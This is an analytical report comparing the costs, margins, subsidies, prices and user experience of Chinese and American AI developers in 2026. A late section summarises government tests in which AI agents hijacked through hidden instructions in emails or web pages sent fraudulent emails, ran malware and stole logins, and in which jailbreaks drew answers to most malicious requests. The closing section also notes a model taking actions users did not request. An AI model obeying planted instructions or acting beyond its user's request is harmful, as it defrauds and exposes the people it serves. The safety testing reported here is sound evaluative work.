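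DeepSeek no longer gets all its money from High-Flyer. It raised 50 billion yuan from outside investors in June and sought as much again in August, according to *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). Fifty billion yuan would pay for about two and a half years of infrastructure at the recent rate of spending. Most of the new investors have no votes and can't sell for five years, so they have little power to demand higher prices. That may change after DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai.

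### The 545% calculation

DeepSeek had made a similar claim about its margins in March 2025, when it published an overview of how it served V3 and R1. It reported its traffic and computing use for one day in late February and calculated what it would have earned if it had billed every token at R1's price.

| Type of token | Billion tokens in the day | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
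| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |

The total is about $562,000. On the cost side, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The profit is $475,000, or 545% of the cost, which equals a gross margin of 84.5%. The 82.9% reported for 2026 is close, although DeepSeek had changed its models and its prices by then.

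DeepSeek warned that its real revenue was much lower, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the chatbot was free and it gave discounts at night. At V3's prices of $0.07, $0.27 and $1.10, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, for a margin of 69%. DeepSeek would have needed to charge for 31% of its tokens at those prices to cover the rent.

DeepSeek probably charged for far fewer tokens than the calculation assumes. If revenue in early 2026 was ten times the total for 2025, as 张 reports, DeepSeek earned about $7 million in 2025, compared with the $205 million a year that the calculation implies. A year of computing at February's level would have cost $32 million, so actual revenue would have covered less than a quarter of it. The 545% figure is a plausible estimate of the profit on a paid R1 token, but not of DeepSeek's overall profit.

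### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, have heavier losses relative to sales. In 2025 Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan, according to TMTPost. MiniMax had revenue of about 537 million yuan and lost nearly 1.7 billion yuan.

Their prospectuses are more useful for judging prices because they break down the gross margin. Zhipu's margin on its cloud business, which includes API sales, fell from 76% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2024 and −0.4% in the first half of 2025. By 2024, Zhipu was therefore selling access to its models for about what it cost to serve them. Its overall gross margin was still about 50%, because most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers.

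This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer accepting a thin margin, and the timing fits the price war that began in May 2024. Zhipu may have a wider margin now. If its cost per token stayed the same, the 83% increase in its API prices in early 2026 would have raised the margin from about zero to 45%.

MiniMax looked more like DeepSeek, in that the users who got a service at or below cost were mainly consumers. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's gross margin was about 69% on API and other business services but under 5% on consumer apps.

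Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash, after a funding round of $500 million. That would cover losses at Zhipu's rate for about three years. The cash balance does not show the margin on Kimi, which could be healthy given that Moonshot charges several times as much per token as DeepSeek.

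### Money from other businesses

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for models out of their profits from shopping, games and advertising. Economists call this cross-subsidy.

Tencent's capital spending rose by 176% to 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, Eastmoney reported. That was nearly five times what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in seven months. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was −13.8 billion yuan, but it would have been +37.6 billion without advance payments for AI computing. Tencent's older businesses generated most of the money for this spending, whereas a specialist laboratory that spent this way would need new investors every few months.

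Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described a plan to use computing power first for the company's own models, then for applications, and finally for rental to others. Under such a plan, a model could be worth building even if it lost money for years.

The other two have made commitments of similar size. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026.

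Direct evidence of cross-subsidy is easiest to find in consumer apps. For Lunar New Year 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for gifts and discounts to attract people to its Qwen app, and Tencent set aside 1 billion for its Yuanbao chatbot. Alibaba's promotion budget was more than six times DeepSeek's revenue for January to July.

It is harder to judge whether API prices are below cost, because none of the three companies publishes a gross margin for its model business. Their accounts show that they could sell tokens below cost, but not whether they do. The same is true of Google.

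### Anthropic's margins

The most complete American accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter figures on 2 November.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.748 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its margin for those six months was between −496% and 85%, depending on which costs are subtracted.

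| Measure | Costs subtracted from revenue | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Serving customers | 85% |
| Margin after computing | All computing and infrastructure, including training | 45% |
| Adjusted operating margin | All operating costs except share-based pay and some other non-cash items | 10% |
| Operating margin | All operating costs | −4% |
| Net margin | Everything, including changes in the value of financing instruments | −496% |

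*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the cost of revenue used to calculate the gross margin, $2.4 billion, which Kahn took from the filing. The margin after computing uses the total in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this exceeds the total for all computing, so it is probably Anthropic's entire research budget, including salaries.

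Anthropic's net loss is weak evidence about its prices, because about $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financing instruments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Investors had lent Anthropic money that they could convert into shares. Those claims became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the half-year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

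Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis also put the margin on inference at 85% and the margin on each additional dollar of revenue at nearly 90%, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, in which 许 summarises their discussion. 许 cautions that such measures are not interchangeable.

Anthropic's gross margin was much lower a year earlier. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue had risen by 135% since the first half of 2025, which puts it at about $1.02 billion in that period. Revenue was then $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%. Like Zhipu, Anthropic was earning little more than it cost to serve its customers, even though its prices were among the highest on the market.

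One accounting choice raises Anthropic's 85% gross margin. When Amazon, Microsoft or Google sells Claude through its cloud service, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. SemiAnalysis reads the filing as showing that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these channels. Assuming the cloud companies keep a fifth of each sale, counting their share as a direct cost would lower the gross margin to about 75%.

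### The third quarter and the price of computing

Between July and September, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

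Price cuts had a smaller effect. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower-priced new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter sales, and increased use added several times as much revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted Anthropic's. If so, the summer's price competition had cost Anthropic relatively little by the end of September.

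Computing costs mattered more. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic* calculates that the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the expensive short-term contracts made up about half of the computing bill. American developers can run short of computing capacity too. Anthropic covered the cost of the shortage out of its margin, whereas DeepSeek passed the cost on to customers through peak prices.

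### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has tried to avoid such shortages by signing large long-term contracts. Published totals range from $475 billion to $895 billion, partly because reporters had to add up the contracts themselves. The first filing left the total blank, as Rijo noted.

- Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with leases of computing chips.
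- Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.
- The amended filing gives $895.4 billion. This covers all purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September, including short-term contracts and leases that have not started.

The last figure is the best because it comes from the company itself and is the most complete. It is a promise to spend over many years, not a debt due now. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all the rest due by 2045.

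Anthropic's payments due before 2031 average about $105 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Quartz (2026) reported that one contract, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SemiAnalysis was less worried because Anthropic can leave some of its agreements at short notice.

Anthropic's customers are much less firmly committed. Many can reduce their spending with little or no notice, and at the end of September the company had only $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing, and it would have a strong reason to cut prices to put idle chips to use. It warns investors in the filing that it may have to lower its prices.

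### OpenAI and the size of the losses

The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's main computing supplier and one of its largest shareholders.

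More recent figures are limited. 张 gives OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $5.7 billion and its gross margin as 39%, and contrasts that margin with DeepSeek's 82.9%. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI's margin covers the whole company, while DeepSeek's covers only API sales. DeepSeek's overall margin of 44.6% is a better comparison, and is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

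The table compares losses with revenue. The companies define their losses differently, so small differences mean nothing.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Loss | Loss per unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion (operating) | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | 0.48 billion yuan | 0.72 billion yuan (net) | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion (operating) | 1.6 |
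| MiniMax | 2025 | 0.54 billion yuan | 1.7 billion yuan | 3.2 |
| Zhipu | 2025 | 0.72 billion yuan | 3.2 billion yuan (adjusted net) | 4.4 |

Zhipu and MiniMax depended most heavily on investors relative to their sales, but the American companies have had far more outside money to spend. Outside money alone therefore does not explain why Chinese tokens are cheaper. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was about 115 times DeepSeek's net loss at its 2026 annual rate. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and still had $131 billion of it left. DeepSeek's funding round in June was worth about $7.4 billion.

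### How much of the discount thin margins could explain

Because Anthropic's gross margin is high, a rival could charge much less without being more efficient. If serving customers costs Anthropic 15 cents of every dollar it charges, a rival with the same costs could charge 85% less and still break even on inference.

Zhipu's price in the summer of 2026 was within that range. It charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, 82% less than the $25 Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8. At Anthropic's average margin, a million tokens of Opus output would have cost about $3.75 to produce. Zhipu could have had the same costs and still made a small profit on each token. Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro output as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5, which would leave a 70% margin at Anthropic's costs.

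This can't explain DeepSeek's prices. In July it charged $0.87 for V4 Pro's output, less than a quarter of the $3.75 that Opus output probably cost Anthropic. If DeepSeek only broke even on V4 Pro, its cost was also $0.87. If it earned its average API margin, its cost was about $0.15, or one twenty-fifth of Anthropic's probable cost.

This calculation applies company-wide margins to single models and covers only output, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But DeepSeek's cost advantage is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were far off, and it fits the technical evidence that V4 Pro uses few parameters for each token. DeepSeek's prices are low mainly because its costs are low. Thin margins explained much of Zhipu's low pricing in 2025 but may explain less of it now.

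### Chinese vouchers, electricity and state investment

Governments may also have lowered these costs. Several Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing. In early 2024 the *Financial Times* found that at least 17 city governments had promised them, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 per company. Larger programmes followed, with Shenzhen promising up to 500 million yuan a year for training models and Shanghai announcing 600 million yuan in computing vouchers in July 2025.

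Together, the Shenzhen and Shanghai programmes come to 1.1 billion yuan, a tenth of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in seven months. The vouchers are spread over many companies, mostly start-ups and businesses that adopt AI. They can enable a small company to train a model, but they are too small to determine prices across the industry.

Shanghai added 300 million yuan in vouchers for using models. The vouchers cover part of the customer's bill, so the customer pays less without the developer having to lower its posted price.

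Electricity discounts go mainly to the conglomerates. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, including those of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The discount was meant to offset the chips' power use, which was 30% to 50% higher than that of Nvidia's for the same work. Even with the extra electricity, a data centre paying half price would spend 25% to 35% less on power. Since electricity makes up about 6% of the cost of running a chip, the discount lowers the total by about 2%.

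State investments are much larger. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. That March, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested at least 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu, equal to 57% of its adjusted loss for the year. State funds were also among the investors competing for a stake in DeepSeek, according to 黄.

The cities received shares for their money, however, and private investors were also buying into Zhipu. The state subsidised Zhipu only to the extent that it paid more, or asked for less in return, than a private investor would have. Still, the money helped Zhipu to keep selling API access at about cost.

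### Chinese rules on selling below cost

Article 14 of China's Price Law of 1997 forbids businesses to sell below cost in order to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions for goods such as perishables and surplus stock. The Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar ban for companies that dominate their market.

In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed changes to the Price Law that would define illegal below-cost selling more precisely. The changes were part of a campaign against what officials call involution, competition so fierce that a whole industry stops making money. The best-known cases were solar panels, electric cars and food delivery, but the proposed wording is general enough to cover the price of tokens.

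To apply the law to AI, regulators would have to decide what "cost" means. If it means the cost of serving a customer, DeepSeek is well within the law, based on its reported API margin, and Zhipu was on the borderline in early 2025. If it includes research and training, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax all sell below cost. Regulators would also have to show that a company meant to drive out competitors, which is difficult in a market with dozens of them. The law could eventually set a floor under Chinese prices, but for now it is mainly a warning to companies.

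### American tax breaks

American states support data centres mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

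Companies that own data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, benefit directly. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if the owners pass on some of the saving through lower rents.

These two states gave up about twelve times as much revenue as Shanghai and Shenzhen promised in computing vouchers. Much of the American money supports ordinary cloud computing, so the comparison exaggerates the difference for AI. But as a share of costs, the tax exemption is at least as valuable as cheap Chinese electricity. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Without the exemption, a 6% sales tax on that equipment would add about 5% to the total.

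Since 2025, the federal government has also let companies again deduct the full price of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, this is worth about 3% of the equipment's price compared with spreading the deduction evenly over five years. The benefit is smaller for companies without taxable profits.

### Is public support large enough to explain the price gap?

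The known public support for DeepSeek is much too small to explain its low prices. In July, its output price for V4 Pro was 97% below that of Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek spent 17% of its API revenue on serving customers. If a government had covered that entire cost, DeepSeek could have cut its prices by only 17% while earning the same profit per token.

Even if undisclosed vouchers had paid for half of DeepSeek's computing, its API margin without them would still have been about 66%. No Chinese programme described here comes close to covering half of a large developer's computing bill.

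In July 2026 Moonshot charged 17 times as much as DeepSeek for output from its flagship model. National policy can't account for a difference that large, because both companies could apply for Chinese vouchers and sell shares to state funds. Local deals might account for a little of it, but cities don't always publish what they give to individual companies.

Public money probably mattered more to Zhipu, whose margin on API sales was −0.4% in early 2025 and which lost more than four yuan for every yuan of revenue that year. A voucher covering 10% of its inference costs would have raised that margin to nearly 10%, and the 1.8 billion yuan from the three cities paid for several months of losses. Without that support, Zhipu might have had to raise its prices before 2026.

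## User experience: product comparisons, service records and safety tests

Most people who use these models do so through a chatbot app and never see a price per token. Some pay a monthly fee, but far more pay nothing. Even a free service can waste their time when it is slow or unavailable, and some services put their data at risk.

### Free and paid plans

ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, was entirely free from its launch in 2023 until 24 June 2026, when ByteDance added three paid plans. The monthly prices in the table come from 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, which converts the American prices at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

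| App | Free use in summer 2026 | Paid plans, yuan per month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Everyday chat and some office tasks | 68, 200, 500 |
| Kimi | Limited | 49, 99, 199, 699 |
| Qwen | Basic functions | – |
| Yuanbao | Basic functions | – |
| DeepSeek | Chatbot | – |
| ChatGPT | Unlimited text; limited images and voice | 54, 135, 677, 1,355 |
| Claude | Limited | 135, then 677 to 1,355 |
| Gemini | Limited | 135 |

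Doubao's standard plan costs half as much as ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro or the paid version of Gemini. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT Go for $8, or about 54 yuan, which is less than any Doubao plan. Chinese users complained online that Doubao cost more than ChatGPT, according to 虎嗅's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), which is true of the cheapest plans. 虎嗅 puts the average price Chinese users will accept at 48.3 yuan a month, just below the price of Kimi's cheapest plan.

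Doubao's paid plans mainly offer a stronger model and more use of it. The standard plan gives at least five times the free allowance for office tasks. The 200-yuan plan gives four times the standard allowance and the 500-yuan plan ten times, so both cost 50 yuan per standard allowance, 26% less than the standard plan.

In August, OpenAI removed the limit on text messages for free accounts (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Free users got the small GPT-5.6 Luna model and a button that makes it reason for longer (Сизов, 2026, *ChatGPT пропонує необмежені текстові чати для безкоштовних користувачів*). ByteDance promised to leave Doubao's free functions unchanged. Someone who only wants to chat therefore pays nothing in either country, and prices differ between the two countries only for mid-priced plans.

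### Who pays for the free users

龙 cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Doubao's computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day, while its revenue was under 1 million. If "tens of millions" means 20 million to 90 million, computing cost an average of 1.7 to 7.8 yuan a month for each of Doubao's 345 million monthly users. A brokerage's estimate is much higher, at 132 million to 240 million yuan a day, but it may cover more than Doubao, because 虎嗅 presents it alongside the total traffic of ByteDance's models, which includes business customers.

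DeepSeek's chatbot seems far cheaper to run than Doubao. The company's reported accounts imply that it spent 182 million to 263 million yuan on free users in seven months. That is 0.2 to 0.3 yuan per month for each of its about 129 million monthly users, less than a fifth of the lowest figure for Doubao. Both estimates rest on unaudited reports, but a large gap is plausible because Doubao also makes images and video.

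Subscriptions could cover Doubao's costs only if an unusually large share of its users paid. Morgan Stanley assumed that between 0.3% and 3% would, according to 钛媒体. At 68 yuan a month per subscriber, that would bring in 0.2 to 2 yuan a month per user, and only the top of that range would cover even the lowest cost estimate. ByteDance has not said how many people pay.

OpenAI has far more paying customers. By December 2026 ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That is about 8% of weekly users, and the share of monthly users would be somewhat lower.

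OpenAI also sells advertising, which it labels, keeps separate from the answers and shows to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no advertisements. By October OpenAI offered advertising in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

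Advertising income is still small for an audience of that size. In August it was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), or about 8 cents a month for each weekly user. 虎嗅 says advertising falls far short of covering Doubao's costs too. Free chat in both countries still depends on paying customers, investors or a parent company's other profits.

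### How users reacted to Doubao's charges

News of Doubao's charges made many people angry. In an online poll in May, 88,000 of 91,000 participants said they would not pay, according to 中国企业家's *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* (2026). Early subscribers told the magazine that the paid version differed little from the free one, and some waited more than two minutes for the app to start a task at busy times.

The poll was a poor forecast, since anyone could vote and voters could keep using the free version without paying. Doubao lost 6.1 million monthly users in May, before it had charged anyone. 钛媒体 reported that it reached a record 382 million in June, more than Qwen and DeepSeek combined.

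钛媒体 also interviewed some of the first subscribers, whose opinions depended on whether they could put a value on the results. A blogger found the paid version much faster at collecting articles from other accounts, and saw no errors when she checked. But her allowance ran out after a few spreadsheets and took hours to recover. An online seller on the 200-yuan plan said it helped her earn at least 2,000 yuan more a month. A chemistry teacher liked the virtual experiments it designed but found 68 yuan expensive on his salary.

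Baidu had earlier charged 49.9 yuan a month for the best version of its chatbot, from November 2023 until April 2025. By then rivals were offering strong models for free, so it was hard for a consumer app to charge for better answers alone. ByteDance is instead charging for finished work.

### What the New Year gifts bought

Chinese companies have made their apps free and even paid people to try them. For Lunar New Year 2026, Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan for Qwen and Tencent budgeted 1 billion for Yuanbao.

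*AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Qwen's monthly users rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, fell to between 170 million and 190 million, and passed 200 million again in June. By then Qwen had kept about half of the 250 million users it gained in February. If Alibaba spent its whole budget, each remaining new user cost about 23 yuan, or more if some would have joined anyway.

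Tencent's campaign was less successful. Tencent counted 114 million monthly users at the end of the promotion. 杜 and 罗 put the June figure at 79 million, nearly 40% below the February peak by their own measure.

Qwen compares less well on how often people open each app. The September figures come from the research firm QuestMobile, as reported in 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026) and 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). The June figures come from another firm, Xsignal.

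| App | Monthly users | Uses per user in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 419 million (September) | 72 |
| Qwen | 158 million (September) | Under 20 |
| DeepSeek | 123 million (September) | 66 |
| Yuanbao | 79 million (June) | 39 |
| Kimi | Between 10 and 100 million (June) | 26 |

Xsignal counted 528 million Doubao users in June, while QuestMobile counted 382 million. Xsignal's figure is higher partly because it includes people who use the website, so the two firms' numbers aren't interchangeable.

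Alibaba's gifts brought in many people who rarely open the app. DeepSeek's users opened its app more than three times as often, although all the costs DeepSeek recorded over seven months came to less than half of Alibaba's gift budget. Doubao also kept gaining users after the holiday, so its total use rose by about 3% from June to September even though the average user opened it 6% less often.

These campaigns were penetration pricing with a price below zero, but the companies were mostly competing with each other for Chinese users. 杜 and 罗 think this may have been the last big round of giveaways, because companies now care more about paid use than about the number of monthly users.

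### Buying something with Doubao and with ChatGPT

The chatbot Doubao has a feature in China called "Ask Doubao before you buy", which connects it to the shopping service of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. Someone who wants new headphones can compare the options with Doubao's help, then buy a pair from Douyin's store. In June, ByteDance was also testing group-buying offers from local businesses, 中国企业家 reported.

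An American using the free version of ChatGPT can describe what they need and press a button for longer reasoning if the products are hard to compare. ChatGPT may also show a labelled advertisement from an outside company, separate from the answer. OpenAI earns money by showing the advertisement, while ByteDance can earn money from the sale itself.

According to 中国企业家, this differs fundamentally from OpenAI's attempts at shopping because ByteDance owns a complete online store. Owning the store also gives ByteDance a reason to favour goods sold on Douyin, much as OpenAI has a reason to please advertisers.

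The difference depends more on the kind of company than on its country. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no store to send customers to, while Google and ByteDance both had large advertising businesses long before they had chatbots.

Chinese users also use AI inside apps they already have for payments and travel. Alipay's assistant helps with bills, local trips and savings, and WeChat's assistant can find and open mini-programs within the app. 杨 reports that AI features inside other apps reached 639 million people in September, compared with 546 million for standalone AI apps. Chatbot rankings therefore understate the reach of Alibaba and Tencent.

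### Tools that do office work

Doubao's paid version can operate a user's computer and browser, with permission. 龙 describes a test in which Doubao sorted the files in a folder, found the text meant for a particular date and scheduled it as a post on the social network Weibo. The paid version also comes with its own document and spreadsheet programs.

Chinese customers seem more willing to pay for AI office assistants. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that in early November, Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work had more than 8 million. WorkBuddy's annualized revenue was over $500 million, about four times DeepSeek's in early 2026. Tencent based the WorkBuddy figure on a single week of sales, so it could fall quickly.

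Customers are also willing to pay for coding tools. 中国企业家 reported in June that Zhipu had raised the price of its coding subscription several times and still could not meet demand, while ByteDance had not updated its coding model since February. American developers built much of their business on such tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tencent's price increases for its assistants suggest that consumer chat may stay free in China while professional tools become steadily more expensive.

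### Speed

Kimi K3 was the slowest of six leading models that Taboga compared in July 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the fastest by a wide margin.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 177 | 6 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 | 14 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 15 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58 | 17 seconds |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 19 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | 30 seconds |

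K3 took longer to finish tasks partly because it wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model on the same tests. It also generated tokens more slowly than Sol, so it would take about four times as long to finish a task as a model that wrote the median number of tokens at Sol's speed.

The delay could easily cost more than K3 saves. Even if both models wrote 10,000 output tokens for a task, K3 would take about five minutes and Sol about two and a half. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour waited for the result, the extra time would cost about $2.60. K3 cost between 9 cents and $1 less per task than Sol, depending on the estimate. The delay matters much less if the programmer does something else in the meantime.

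Chinese companies made both the fastest and the slowest model in the comparison, so a developer's country did not determine its model's speed. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was fast and also one of the cheapest models. These speeds can change with traffic and with the chips a company uses.

### Outages and rationing

DeepSeek's service broke down on 8, 21, 24 and 28 May 2026. Eastmoney attributes the breakdowns to a 66.7% increase in users while computing capacity grew by only 8.3%. If both figures cover the same period, computing capacity per user fell by 35%.

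DeepSeek was cutting prices over the same period. It announced that its 75% discount on V4 Pro would become permanent on 22 May, one day after the second breakdown and two days before the third. Tokens were very cheap, but the service was sometimes unavailable, and a business that depends on the model can lose months of savings in a few hours of downtime.

DeepSeek began charging peak prices in August, while Moonshot rationed its service in other ways. After releasing K3 in July, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions and, as 杜 and 罗 report, restricted some of its consumer services to give paying users priority. Doubao's queues and allowances have a similar effect.

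All three Chinese companies struggled to serve their users in 2026, and export controls on chips probably made this harder to fix. Anthropic also ran short of computing power, but unlike Moonshot it had enough revenue to buy expensive short-term capacity. Showing that American services are more reliable would require comparing how much of the year each service was available, not just listing DeepSeek's service problems.

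### Access to Claude in China

Some Chinese customers would gladly pay American prices for Claude but can't do so openly, because Anthropic does not offer it in China. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu, identified by the pseudonym Cheng Xiao, who considers Claude "smarter" at complex coding. To use it, Cheng had to run a virtual private network to hide the computer's location and pay an intermediary to add money to the account. When Anthropic blocked the latest account, Cheng switched to OpenAI's Codex.

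Besides Claude's own price, Cheng has to pay for network access and an intermediary, and risks losing the account in the middle of a project. Restrictions like these give Chinese developers some protection at home. They also make it misleading to compare Doubao's price with Claude's as if both were equally available to the same customer. In China, Doubao competes on price and quality mainly with Qwen, Yuanbao and DeepSeek.

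Chinese models face a much lower barrier in the United States than American models face in China. Li Jianian, the entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server, could simply download it. Chinese models therefore put more pressure on prices in the United States than American models put on prices in China.

### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

A criminal can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in emails or web pages, which the agent then follows instead of its user's. In September 2025 CAISI tested this in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

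Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. The ratio alone doesn't give the level of risk. If the American agents obeyed 1% of the time, DeepSeek's would have obeyed 12% of the time, and if the American agents obeyed 5% of the time, DeepSeek's would have obeyed 60%. In either case, a company that lets an agent handle its email would have good reason to pay more for a safer model.

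CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models to 8%. This weakness matters more to society than to ordinary users, who don't want to jailbreak the model. But a business that offers the model to the public has to add its own filters, which cost money and can fail.

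Both results concern DeepSeek alone, so they can't establish a difference between Chinese and American developers in general. DeepSeek has since replaced all the models in that study, and V4 or V4.1 could be better or worse. A new test covering several companies from each country would be more useful than another price comparison, because office assistants such as WorkBuddy and Doubao Work are gaining control of people's files and browsers.

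### Political answers

The evidence for a national difference is stronger on political questions. In the September 2025 study, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, found a similar problem with Moonshot's model. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier results.

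In Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most heavily censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The similarity between two unrelated companies' models suggests a common cause, which may be China's 2023 rules on generative AI. These require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". They apply to services inside China, which would help explain why Kimi was much less censored in English.

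CAISI is part of the American government and chose the questions, so the exact percentages depend on what it considers a party narrative. But its choice of questions can't easily explain why the same model answered so differently in different languages.

How a cheap model discusses the Communist Party makes little difference to its value for many buyers, because a program that corrects code or sorts invoices rarely has to discuss the subject. It matters more to a newspaper, a school or a company that answers customers in Chinese.

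### Data protection

Chinese law also requires the country's companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are, according to Taboga, who cites the 2017 cybersecurity and national intelligence laws and the 2021 data security law. A Chinese developer that stores users' data in Europe could therefore still have to give it to the Chinese state.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also demand data that American companies store abroad, but they need a warrant or another legal order, which the company can challenge in court. A European hospital may therefore have doubts about both countries' services, though it has more protection when a court can review a demand for data than when an intelligence service makes one in secret.

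Other privacy problems come from individual companies' mistakes. Taboga reports that an earlier version of Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger in 2026. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 can make decisions the user did not ask for when a request is unclear. OpenAI's advertising raises a different privacy concern, although the company says advertisers cannot see people's chats.

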